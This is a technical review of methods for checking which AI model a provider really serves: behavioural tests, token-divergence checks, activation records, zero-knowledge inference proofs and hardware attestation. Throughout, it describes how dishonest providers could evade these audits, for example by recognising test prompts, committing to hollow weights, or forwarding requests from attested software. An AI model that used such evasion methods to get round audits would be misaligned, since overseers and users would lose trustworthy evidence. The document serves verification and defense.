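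The two papers' measurements agree more than their conclusions do. In both, 8-bit copies mostly escape detection, and mixing in answers from the genuine model makes every substitute harder to find. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tried their test against a provider who fully knows how it works. Such a provider might send only the most revealing prompts to the genuine model. The rank test removes the easiest way to cheat, but Cai and colleagues' conclusion about determined providers still seems right.

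### When an honest provider changes a setting

A test this sensitive can also flag changes unrelated to the weights. Zhu and colleagues found that the MMD test flagged one host's copy of Mistral in every trial because the host's software left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, so hardly any matched the reference. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service in about 21% of trials.

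System prompts can also make these tests report a different model when the weights haven't changed. Wang and colleagues tested five small open-weight models with each of three system prompts: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", and a longer customer-service instruction. The MMD test reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases and the rank test in 8. The single space alone caused this error in the MMD test for three of the five models.

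Hidden system prompts are probably common. Wang and colleagues sent inputs to hosts on OpenRouter and compared the input length each host reported with the length of what the researchers had sent. On 44% of 75 endpoints, the reported length didn't match what the model's official template would produce, and in some cases the host had added a hidden system prompt.

Their own test, AgentProv, compares models by which tools they choose rather than by how they write. Many models can now call other programs, for example to send an email or add a calendar event. AgentProv gives the model a simple task and several tools that would all work, such as three email services. Models have stable habits in such choices, so one might pick the first service 70% of the time and another only 20%. AgentProv runs 20 such tasks 50 times each and applies the MMD test to the choices.

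AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of different models that Wang and colleagues tried. In the experiment with added system prompts, it raised one false alarm in 15 cases. But when they mixed GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini, AgentProv no longer detected the substitution once GPT-4o was answering half the requests. Wang and colleagues point out that having to use GPT-4o that often limits how much a developer can save by cheating, though customers could still get the cheaper model half the time.

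In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried these tests on a wider range of permitted changes. They studied coding agents, AI systems that write and run code for a developer. Providers of these agents may legitimately switch a model's step-by-step reasoning on or off, change its sampling settings or serve an official low-precision version. The researchers ran one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations that its documentation or common practice allows. Each of the six existing tests they tried, including AgentProv, wrongly flagged honest providers in at least one configuration. The MMD test and the rank test rejected every honest service with reasoning switched off.

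This study did not reproduce AgentProv's low false-alarm rate. Across all the models Lu and colleagues tested, AgentProv wrongly flagged 20% of honest services, even in their default configuration. Lu and colleagues had rebuilt AgentProv from its published description, so differences between the two versions may explain some of the gap.

More testing makes this problem worse. In the yes-or-no example, suppose an honest provider adds a permitted system prompt that lowers the share of "yes" answers from 80% to 76%. The auditor has a 15% chance of accusing this provider after 100 questions and an 82% chance after 1,000. Lu and colleagues measured the same effect with some of their evidence. When they compared honest services only with the default configuration, four times as much testing raised the average false-alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

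Zhou and colleagues' definition of service integrity allows for small differences. The distance between what the service produces and what the contracted model would produce must stay below some tolerance, *ε*. Such a tolerance can also let substitutions through, because Lu and colleagues found that permitted changes can alter behaviour more than substitutions do. On their scale, three permitted configurations of Qwen3.5-27B were between 4.6 and 13.5 units from the default, while three unauthorised variants, including a 4-bit copy and one with its refusals removed, were only 1.7 to 3.1 units away. A tolerance wide enough to accept all three permitted configurations would also have accepted all three unauthorised variants.

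CertClaim instead starts from a *deployment contract*, a list of the configurations the provider may use. The auditor runs the genuine model in each of them and compares the service with every one. Write *p*_g for the probability value that measures how compatible the evidence is with configuration *g*, where a low value means a poor fit. The auditor rejects the provider's claim only if

$$\max_{g} \; p_g \le 0.05$$

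CertClaim rejects a claim only if even the best-fitting permitted configuration explains the evidence poorly. A single configuration must also explain all the evidence. Suppose a substitute works through coding tasks like the genuine model with reasoning on, but answers separate test questions like the genuine model with reasoning off. Each kind of evidence fits some permitted configuration, but no single configuration fits both, so CertClaim rejects the claim.

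The researchers compared CertClaim with the six existing tests in 18 settings, which combined eight claimed models with different tasks and software. Given one substitute and one honest service, CertClaim gave the substitute the more suspicious score 99% of the time on average. No existing test did so more than 77% of the time. CertClaim's rate of false accusations stayed within the researchers' limit in all 18 settings, but that limit allowed for sampling error, and in one setting the test wrongly flagged about 7% of honest services.

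CertClaim still missed some substitutes, mainly models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a close relative. It was also weaker if a developer could recognise test questions and send them to the genuine model. When the genuine model answered half of the separate test questions, CertClaim's detection rate for the 4-bit copy fell to 15%. A simple text classifier trained on ten leaked audits picked out nearly all of the invented coding tasks, but it recognised at most 1.1% of audits that used real problems from the same software projects as other customers' requests. Real problems of this kind are therefore a better choice for audits.

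In practice, the harder problem may be agreeing on the contract, which lists the legitimate settings. Lu and colleagues wrote theirs from public documents, so an accused provider could reply that it was using a legitimate setting they left out. If providers published the list themselves, they would find accusations much harder to dispute. But they would also have a reason to make the list long, which would make it easier for a substitute model to match one of the listed settings.

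### A developer that tests its hosts

Developers of open-weight models also have reason to want such checks, because people blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, kept getting reports of strange scores on public tests. The company explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that wrong sampling settings caused many of these cases. It then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosts.

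Moonshot released a free testing tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. The tool first checks that the host enforces the right settings, then runs tests that each expose a particular kind of fault. For instance, a short test of reading text in images shows whether image input works at all, while long mathematics problems reveal memory bugs and damage from rounding that short questions would miss. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix faults before users arrive, and it plans to publish a table of results.

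One part of the tool checks how a host's copy of the model calls other programs. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents a version of this check that sends Moonshot's official prompts to the host and compares the resulting tool calls with a record of those made by Moonshot's own service.

This works well for accidental faults, and it helps that the reference comes from the model's developer. It is less useful against fraud, because a dishonest host can download the same prompts and recognise them. It also can't be used to check Moonshot, since Moonshot's own service supplies the correct answers.

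### Closed models

To check a closed model sold by someone other than its developer, outsiders can use the developer's official service in place of the reference weights. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this to examine "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell them. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers.

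Researchers closely tested eight models from each of three resellers, using a fingerprinting tool that sends a few specially written questions and matches the answers to profiles of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint test. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

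Zhang and colleagues caution that lower scores don't identify the model a reseller was using, and that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but not proof. A reseller could also switch models after passing a test. Some intermediaries do pass such tests. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with OpenAI's own service and found no difference for any of them.

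All of this assumes that the official service is genuine. Outsiders have no reference for checking whether OpenAI itself is serving the model it names, because only OpenAI has the weights. They can still compare the service's current answers with its past ones, for example by running Gao and colleagues' test with last month's answers as the reference.

Cheaper methods make it possible to monitor a service continuously. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their method costs $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Checking hourly, Chauvin's team flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. When the team asked two of the hosts about the changes, neither would share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

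That method needs word probabilities, but *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer one that needs only text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely next words have almost the same probability. Suppose a model gives "river" a probability of 40.1% and "stream" 40.0%. With randomness turned down, it will nearly always write "river", but a tiny change to the weights can make "stream" the more likely word. The researchers found such prompts for most of the services they tried, and their method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones.

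An alarm that a model has changed, like Signal's notice that a friend's safety number has changed, doesn't show why the change happened. The absence of an alarm also doesn't show that the developer is serving the model it claims to serve. Suppose a developer shows an auditor model A before release but serves model B to the public from the first day. Outsiders who start monitoring on launch day will record B's answers and see no change as long as the developer keeps serving B.

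The auditor's saved answers from A are of limited help because the developer has already seen those prompts. The auditor can't get reference answers for new prompts without still having access to A.

### Marking the model in advance

An auditor can do better if the provider cooperates before launch. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* describes a system called Summark, which uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. For each model, the auditor makes a secret list of words covering about 30% of the vocabulary, then trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The provider has to run the add-on without being able to copy it or read the list.

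Later, the auditor only has to count how many words in a summary are on the genuine model's list. Suppose 200-word summaries from that model usually contain about 100 of them, give or take seven. If a summary contains only 60, another model almost certainly wrote it. A provider can't easily evade this check by treating test questions differently, because the auditor can check a summary written for any ordinary request.

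The researchers tested this on small open-weight models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Summark detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, and 87.4% for the hardest pair of models. It was less reliable with rounded copies of the smallest model, and detected only 3.6% of the 8-bit copy's summaries on programming tasks.

Translating the summaries into another language and back lowered the average detection rate to 79%. The researchers also trained substitute models to imitate the genuine model's summaries, and in the worst case 63% of the imitations passed.

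Even a perfect result would apply only to the summary. A provider that generates answers and summaries separately can have a cheap model write the answer and the genuine model write the summary. The summary would pass, but the customer would still be relying on the cheap model's answer.

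## Can reruns or mathematical proofs show which model produced an answer?

A host can publish the correct digest of a model's weights, keep the matching files on its disks and still send every request to a cheaper model. The digest identifies a file and stays the same whether or not anyone runs it.

Using a private key, by contrast, leaves evidence. Bob can send Alice's phone a number he hasn't used before and ask for a signature on it, which only someone with her private key can produce. Signal's encryption gives Bob similar evidence in every chat, since a phone without Alice's private keys can't decrypt what he sends her.

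A host can prove that it has a model's weights. The inspector sends a fresh random number, the host hashes it together with all the weights, and the inspector does the same with a trusted copy. But matching results show only that the host had the weights at that moment, and its next answer can still come from a cheaper model. A useful check has to show that the host used those weights to compute a particular answer.

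### Why an exact rerun fails

An auditor who tries to check an answer by rerunning the same prompt on the same weights will usually get a different one, because the serving software picks each *token* (a word or part of a word) partly at random. At each position, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses those scores to choose one.

Switching off the randomness doesn't guarantee that reruns will match. *DiFR* cites an experiment in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through the model Qwen3-235B. The software always chose the highest-scoring token, but the runs produced 80 different answers.

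The same model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 twice. Each time, 1,004 rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds 1,000, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on its type, the software and how many other users' requests it is handling. When two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

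Thinking Machines Lab also showed that software can fix the order of the additions, so the same model on the same hardware gives identical results. An auditor could then check whether the two answers match exactly. But hosts use many kinds of chips and software, so an auditor usually has to tolerate some differences.

### Fixing the random numbers

*DiFR* describes Token-DiFR, a method that removes the deliberate randomness and measures what remains. Software generates its random numbers from a *seed*, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. It commonly picks a token by multiplying each candidate token's random number by a *temperature* setting, adding the result to that token's score and taking the token with the highest total.

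The auditor uses the same seed and feeds the prompt and the provider's whole answer into a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the auditor works out which token should have won, *v*, and how far the provider's token, *p*, fell short of it. With ℓ for a token's score, *g* for its random number and *T* for the temperature, the divergence is

$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_p + T g_p)$$

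Take a sentence that begins "We walked along the", with a temperature of 1. In this invented example, the auditor's copy gives these totals:

| Next token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| stream | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| brook | 3.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 |

"Stream" should be chosen because its total is 0.3 higher than that of "river", the second-highest. If the provider output "stream", the divergence is 0. An honest server whose rounding shifts each score by 0.01 still outputs "stream", because the shifts are too small to close the gap. But a copy of the model with weights rounded to 4 bits might score "river" at 5.4 and "stream" at 4.5. Their totals would be 5.6 and 5.4, so the copy would output "river", and the auditor would record a divergence of 0.3.

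A single token rarely shows whether a provider has altered the model, because honest providers match the auditor's token more than 98% of the time and slightly altered models often match it more than 95% of the time. The auditor averages the divergence over many tokens and caps extreme values so that a few don't dominate the average. Because the auditor always continues from the provider's text, an early disagreement doesn't invalidate later comparisons.

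The paper tested Token-DiFR on three open-weight models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Within 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. Subtler changes took more text to detect. When a provider rounded only the stored intermediate results that a model reuses for each new token, the auditor typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The paper also reports that Token-DiFR can detect 8-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, which the rank test mostly missed.

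Token-DiFR is also harder to evade than a test of how likely the answer's words are on average. When the researchers adjusted the temperature of altered models until that average matched the original model's, the simpler test did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still worked. It also takes little compute, because reading a finished answer in one pass is often three to five times faster than writing it.

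One widely used software package diverged from the reference about as much as rounding the intermediate results did, even though nobody had altered the model. The researchers left it out of their main set of honest services and pointed out that users have to decide which differences they accept. As with CertClaim's list of permitted configurations, somebody has to define what the provider promised.

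The provider also has to disclose how it picks tokens and let the auditor choose the seed. Without that help, an auditor can request answers at temperature zero, which uses no random numbers. Anyone with the weights of an open model can do this today, and it should expose most accidental faults. But a dishonest provider could run the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

### Recording part of the calculation

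An auditor can learn little from tokens because a substitute model often picks the same ones. A model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token, contain much more information but take up a lot of space. Llama 3.1 8B's last layer produces 4,096 activations per token, at two bytes each, so storing them for 32 tokens takes about 262 kilobytes.

*TOPLOC* reduces this to 258 bytes. The provider keeps only the largest activations, which rounding disturbs least, and their positions. It packs them into a compact code and sends it with the answer. The auditor runs the answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations. TOPLOC accepts small differences in the values, whereas an ordinary digest would be useless because the smallest rounding difference would change it completely.

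In TOPLOC's own tests, the method tolerated different chips and reordered arithmetic, and it detected every changed model, prompt and precision without a false alarm. But according to *DiFR*, TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models, and this fails for minor changes such as rounded weights. The paper's own version, Activation-DiFR, combines the activations into a few numbers using random weightings that both sides know. It detected 4-bit copies from two tokens.

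Neither kind of record shows that the model wrote the text. A provider can take an answer from anywhere, run it once through the genuine model and record valid activations. The DiFR paper argues that a provider has no financial motive to do this, because it still has to pay to run the genuine model. That seems too strong, since the same paper says that processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. A provider with a very cheap substitute could still save money. The extra cost also wouldn't deter an attacker who wants to change the answer rather than save money. The paper recommends combining activation records with Token-DiFR, which also checks how the provider chose the tokens.

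All these methods require the auditor to run the genuine model. For an open-weight model, that takes only a download and enough hardware. The developer of a closed model can use these methods to look for faults or tampering in its own service, but outsiders can't use them unless the developer gives access to the weights to somebody the outsiders trust.

### Proving the calculation

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone check a statement without learning the secret behind it. For a hosted model, the provider first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, which works like a digest but can include random data so that it reveals nothing about the weights. After answering a request, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights, applied to the prompt, give the answer. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment without having the weights.

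It may seem odd that checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, and there is a simple shortcut for checking that. Suppose the provider claims that

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The auditor picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10. Multiplying the second grid by them gives 65 and 87, and multiplying the first grid by those gives 239 and 543. Multiplying the claimed answer by 1 and 10 also gives 239 and 543. If the provider had written 49 instead of 50 in the claimed answer, the last number would have been 533 instead of 543. For grids of 1,000 by 1,000, the full calculation takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes about three million.

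A provider that knew the random numbers in advance could prepare a wrong grid that passes, so it has to commit to its grids before it sees them. Modern systems derive the random numbers from a digest of those commitments, so the auditor needn't send anything and other people can check the same proof later. They also extend the check to every layer of the model and use more elaborate mathematics so that the auditor doesn't need to see the grids.

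These proofs need exact arithmetic, but models normally run on rounded numbers whose results depend on the order of addition. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) deals with this by converting a model into a version that uses only whole numbers and has exactly one correct result at every step. The proof then works with remainders after division by a number of about 2.13 billion, so a cheater could try to substitute a wrong value that has the same remainder as the correct one. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 gives 3, so 3 could pass in place of 15. *Sable* prevents this by proving that no value in a check ever gets large enough to wrap around.

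The provider has to serve the whole-number version, which isn't quite the same as the ordinary model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agreed on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the ordinary versions on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. That may be good enough for users, but a safety auditor should test the whole-number version, because the proofs cover that one.

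### From 15 minutes to seconds

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang's system zkLLM proved an inference by a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *DiFR* repeats an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove at this rate. The estimate assumes a separate proof for every token and looks far too high. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per weight and token, which fits the figures only if one zkLLM proof covers about 2,000 tokens.

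Two open-source systems from November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers from several universities and the cryptography company StarkWare, and presents it in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Sable comes from the company MoonMath.ai. Most of the FlashProve figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and Solberg describes what each proof covers.

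| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B: about 32 billion weights, all active |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or 44 per second |
| Cost relative to ordinary inference | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
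| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | One next token, by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |

The two overhead figures aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's is measured against a standard serving program and Sable's against its own program for the whole-number model. FlashProve reaches its speed by processing requests in batches of 24. At 110 tokens per second, a full batch of 1,024-token requests takes nearly four minutes, so its proofs would normally arrive well after the answers.

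FlashProve's default setting proves only that the last token is the one the model ranks highest after the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser rule. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes. Sable handles both cases, but it can't keep closed weights secret, and Solberg estimates that they would leak after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models, where it saves the auditor from running the model.

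The FlashProve team also used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol accepts only true statements and hides the weights. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match. Nobody has formally verified the prover, the program that makes the proofs. That is a bigger risk for the developer's secrets than for the auditor, because a sound verifier rejects a false proof however the provider made it, but a faulty prover could reveal something about the weights.

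At 72 times the normal cost, few providers would prove every answer. They could instead prove one in 100, which would add about 72% to the cost. The auditor has to choose the answer after the provider has sent it, since otherwise the provider could use the genuine model only when it expects to need a proof. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model for 5% of answers, the chance that 60 randomly chosen requests for proofs expose it is

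$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

The computation needed for proofs will probably keep falling. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, describes a talk on how researchers have narrowed the gap between proving and ordinary inference over the past two years. The report considers real-time proofs for the most advanced models increasingly plausible in the coming years. But some reported progress is still partly projection. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's layers separately, but it measures complete layers only at sizes well below that of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and extrapolates from there.

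### What a commitment refers to

A proof ties an answer to a commitment, but it doesn't show that the commitment is to the advertised model. Anyone can download Sable's open weights and recompute the commitment, which is the root of a Merkle tree, but outsiders can't do this with a closed model. A provider could therefore commit to a small model from the start and give valid proofs that it wrote every answer. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) cites work on a "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which the committed weights make the calculation trivial.

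An auditor can check, without receiving the weights, that the public is getting the model it tested. Before release, the auditor asks the developer for proofs with the answers to its safety tests and records the commitment to the weights used in those proofs. If the developer later proves a public answer against the same commitment, the same weights produced the test answers and the public one. This would expose a developer that shows the auditor model A and serves model B from launch day, since B's answers would not come with valid proofs for A's commitment. Tests on answers alone could not detect that switch. The auditor still wouldn't know how A was trained, but its test results would apply to the weights that people are using.

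FlashProve's hiding commitment covers only about 16 million requests, which a popular service could use up quickly if it proved every answer. The provider would then need a new commitment, and the auditor would need evidence that it contains the same weights as the old one. Repeating some of the safety tests with proofs would provide some evidence, but a proof that the weights are the same would be better.

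### Checking only a few steps

Researchers also published two cheaper designs in March 2026. Both sample parts of the calculation instead of proving all of it.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to the weights and to every activation behind an answer. The auditor picks a number at random from the model's output and asks for the inputs and weights that produced it. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 4 and the weights are 2 and −1. The result should be 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, so the check would fail if the provider had recorded 5. The auditor then picks one of the inputs, checks it in the same way and continues back through the layers to the prompt.

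Following a path back to the prompt matters because a single randomly chosen activation would often come from an early layer and pass, and the researchers found that discrepancies typically appear only in the later layers. The provider also can't change the prompt, so every path ends at something the auditor already knows.

This takes the provider milliseconds, compared with minutes for older full proofs. In experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, models that behaved very differently from the original never passed. But the formal guarantee covers only a provider who runs another model with substantially different outputs, so it might not cover a lightly rounded copy. A provider could also alter the answer and invent activations to fit it. Anchuri and colleagues tried several such attacks without success, but they write that language models allow tampering so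 subtle that detection is very unlikely, and they leave full protection as an open problem.

The method also reveals the sampled weights and activations, so it isn't zero-knowledge. The paper discusses adding secrecy, which would increase the overhead. It also describes a version for two competing providers, assuming at least one is honest. If the two disagree about an answer, they compare their calculations at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they diverge, and so on until they find the first disputed step. For a billion steps, this takes about 30 comparisons, and the auditor has to check only the disputed step.

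*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system designed for closed models. It covers both inference and *fine-tuning*, in which a customer pays a provider to train a model further on the customer's data. The provider divides the model into blocks of neighbouring layers. As the model runs, the provider saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer digests of those numbers.

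Later, the customer picks a block at random. The provider reruns it inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed to stop the operator from reading or altering what is inside. The TEE compares the result with the saved numbers and reports only whether they match, so the weights stay secret. For fine-tuning, the blocks also divide the training into groups of steps, and the customer can check that the provider used the right data and settings. Each block is small, so the TEE doesn't need enough memory to hold the whole model.

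Suppose a provider divides a model into 20 blocks. If it runs a different model throughout, almost any check will catch it. If it runs 19 blocks honestly and tampers with one, checking one block at random has a 5% chance of finding the problem. Checking one random block in each of 30 such answers raises the chance to about 79%. Tampering with one block saves the provider hardly any money, but an attacker could use it to change a few important answers and have a good chance of escaping notice.

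AFTUNE also allows small rounding differences in each block. A provider could try to use that tolerance in every block to push the final answer in a chosen direction. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a paper on the general problem that approximate checks of single layers don't necessarily combine into a check of the whole model.

### Choosing between them

| Method | Extra work | Who can see the weights | What the provider has to do | Cheating it catches, and its main gap |
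|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | One pass by the auditor | The auditor | Share the seed and sampling method | Other models, rounding and wrong settings, but small changes need thousands of tokens |
| TOPLOC | One pass by the auditor, plus 258 bytes per 32 tokens | The auditor | Record activations | Other models and prompts, but not text from elsewhere that the genuine model has only read |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times ordinary inference | Only the provider | Serve a whole-number model and make proofs | Any other weights, but it doesn't check random sampling |
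| Sable | 41 to 50 times ordinary inference | Everyone, since it is for open weights | Serve a whole-number model and make proofs | Any departure from the stated calculation |
| Sampled paths | Milliseconds for the provider | The auditor sees samples | Commit to weights and activations | Very different models, but not all tampering |
| AFTUNE | Saved records and occasional reruns | Only the provider and its TEE | Save records and run a TEE | Other models, but it can miss tampering in one block |

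For an open-weight model on a third-party host, Token-DiFR seems the best option because it adds little overhead and the host has to provide only a seed and a standard way of choosing tokens. Someone without the hardware to run the model could use Sable instead. For closed models, FlashProve gives the strongest evidence without exposing the weights or relying on special hardware, but providers will have to accept its overhead.

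Of these methods, only Token-DiFR's tests at temperature zero work without the provider's help. A Signal user's phone, by contrast, can compute its half of a safety number without Signal's help. If an AI provider doesn't supply seeds, records or proofs, the user can't tell whether it refused or never built the software.

### Prompts and filters outside the proof

A proof covers only the calculation it describes. In Solberg's notation, the provider proves that an answer *y* satisfies

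$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where *W* is the weights, *x* the prompt and *r* the seed for the random choices. The whole served system is larger than that, and the prompt that reaches the model is often longer than the one the user typed.

Say a user asks how to pick a lock, and the operator silently adds 200 words of instructions. If *x* is only the user's question, the operator can't normally prove the answer, even though it used the right weights. If *x* includes the hidden instructions, the proof works, but the user needs some way to know what those instructions were. The operator could publish them or commit to them. A commitment would show that the instructions haven't changed since the audit, while keeping them secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to cover hidden prompts, numerical precision and random sampling in this way. Its verifier checks a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but that figure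 comes from a small test circuit, not a full model.

Reruns have the same limitation, because an auditor who doesn't know the hidden instructions or the documents the service added to the prompt will rerun the wrong prompt.

Filters are harder to cover because they can act before or after the model. If a filter blocks a request, the user gets a refusal that the model never wrote, so a proof about the model doesn't apply. If the operator removes the filter, the model's proofs remain valid while dangerous requests get through. An operator could also prove the filter's calculation, which would take more computation, but the auditor would still need evidence that every request passed through the filter.

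## Can hardware attestation show which model is running?

A provider can cover the prompt and filters as well as the weights by running them all inside a TEE. The processor then signs a statement, called an *attestation*, about the software it loaded. A TEE makes an answer only a few per cent slower, whereas FlashProve and Sable multiply the computation by 41 or more. But the user has to trust the chip that signs the statement, and that chip is usually in a building the provider controls.

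### One connection, step by step

Suppose Bob asks WhatsApp to summarise his unread messages. That takes a larger model than his phone can run, but WhatsApp's encryption exists to keep his messages away from Meta's servers. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which runs AI models in TEEs that Meta's own staff aren't supposed to be able to see into. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes how Bob's phone connects:

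1. When a server starts, its AMD processor computes a digest of the first software it loads, including the firmware, the core of the operating system (the *kernel*) and the start-up settings. This digest is the *measurement*. Each layer of software then checks the digest of the next one before starting it.
2. Bob's phone sends the server a random number, known as a *nonce*, that it has never used before.
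3. Software inside the TEE generates a new key pair for this connection. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement, a digest of the new public key, and a digest of a bundle of supporting evidence, which includes Bob's random number.
4. The phone checks the signature using an AMD key built into the app. It also looks for its own random number and checks that Cloudflare has signed a log entry for the measurement.
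5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts Bob's messages so that only the TEE can read them. Otherwise it sends nothing.

With *m* for the measurement, *K* for the public key and *b* for the bundle, the processor's signature is

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(m,\; H(K),\; H(b)\big)$$

Each part of the statement prevents a different attack. Suppose Mallory controls the server's ordinary operating system but not the TEE. If the statement left out the public key, she could get a genuine statement from the TEE and pass it to Bob with her own key. He would then encrypt his messages to her, as in a key substitution on Signal. If the statement left out the random number, she could break into a TEE once, copy its keys and keep reusing its old statement.

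Models run mostly on separate chips, called GPUs, so the TEE has to include those too. When the server starts, the TEE requests a signed statement from each NVIDIA GPU and shuts down if any GPU isn't genuine or has the wrong firmware. Bob's phone checks only the first TEE it reaches, which then checks the TEEs that run the models.

### Why the weights need their own digest

The measurement covers what a machine loads as it starts, but the machine loads the model's weights later from a disk. A provider could start the approved software, load a cheaper model's weights, and still produce the same attestation.

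*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends that the program in the TEE be a general-purpose loader with no information about any particular model, because anyone who got a copy of the program could extract a secret built into it. It is therefore normal in this design that the same program, with the same measurement, can run many different models.

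*How Tinfoil Proves Exactly What Model Is Running* (Tinfoil, 2026) describes a solution from Tinfoil, a company that hosts open-weight models in TEEs. Its tool, Modelwrap, downloads a specific version of a model, divides the files into 4,096-byte blocks and builds a Merkle tree over them. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but the tree's root is only 32 bytes.

Tinfoil puts the root in a configuration file, and the digest of that file in the kernel's start-up settings, which the processor measures. Changing one weight would therefore change the root, and with it the configuration file, the start-up settings and the measurement.

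The TEE also has to reject any weights that don't match the root. Tinfoil uses *dm-verity*, a Linux kernel feature that Android phones have used since 2013 to detect changes to their system software. Whenever the program reads a block of weights, dm-verity computes the block's digest and follows the tree up to the root. If a single bit is wrong, the program gets an error instead of the data. The attestation therefore shows that the machine can't load any other weights, even though the processor signs it without having read the weights.

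This takes little extra space, because 128 digests fit in one block. The first layer of digests takes up 1/128 as much space as the weights, the next layer 1/128 of that, and so on:

$$\frac{1}{128} + \frac{1}{128^2} + \frac{1}{128^3} + \cdots = \frac{1}{127} \approx 0.8\%$$

Tinfoil measured the same 0.8% in its tests. Building the tree for Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, took about 13 minutes but only has to be done once. Loading a model takes about 80% longer with the checks, but a server usually loads one only when it starts, and the model then runs at full speed.

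For an open-weight model, anyone can download the same version, run Modelwrap and compare the resulting root with the one in the attestation. A company with private weights can also use Modelwrap. Its customers can't compute the root, but they can tell whether it changes.

Tinfoil also has to connect a model's name to the right root, because a customer's request goes first to a router, which picks a server. According to Tinfoil's technical documentation, the router runs in its own TEE. The router's measured code lists a public folder of software releases for each model name. Tinfoil can't change a model's folder in that list without changing the router's measurement, which customers' software checks.

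Tinfoil could still change the model served under a given name. The router accepts the latest release in a model's folder, so if Tinfoil published a release with different weights, the router would start using it. The public log would record the new release, but a customer who wanted the old version would have to notice the entry. The service also offers the model name "auto", which lets the router choose the model.

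### Rebuilding the software

A measurement is a digest of the software, so Bob's phone can check whether it matches an expected value but not whether the software does what its developer says it does. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that building it produces that value.

For example, a provider could publish a program that runs the advertised model, but add one line that forwards every tenth question to a cheaper model elsewhere. If the provider puts the altered program's measurement in the log, every phone will accept it. The log would preserve evidence of the change, but nobody would recognise it without comparing the program with its source code.

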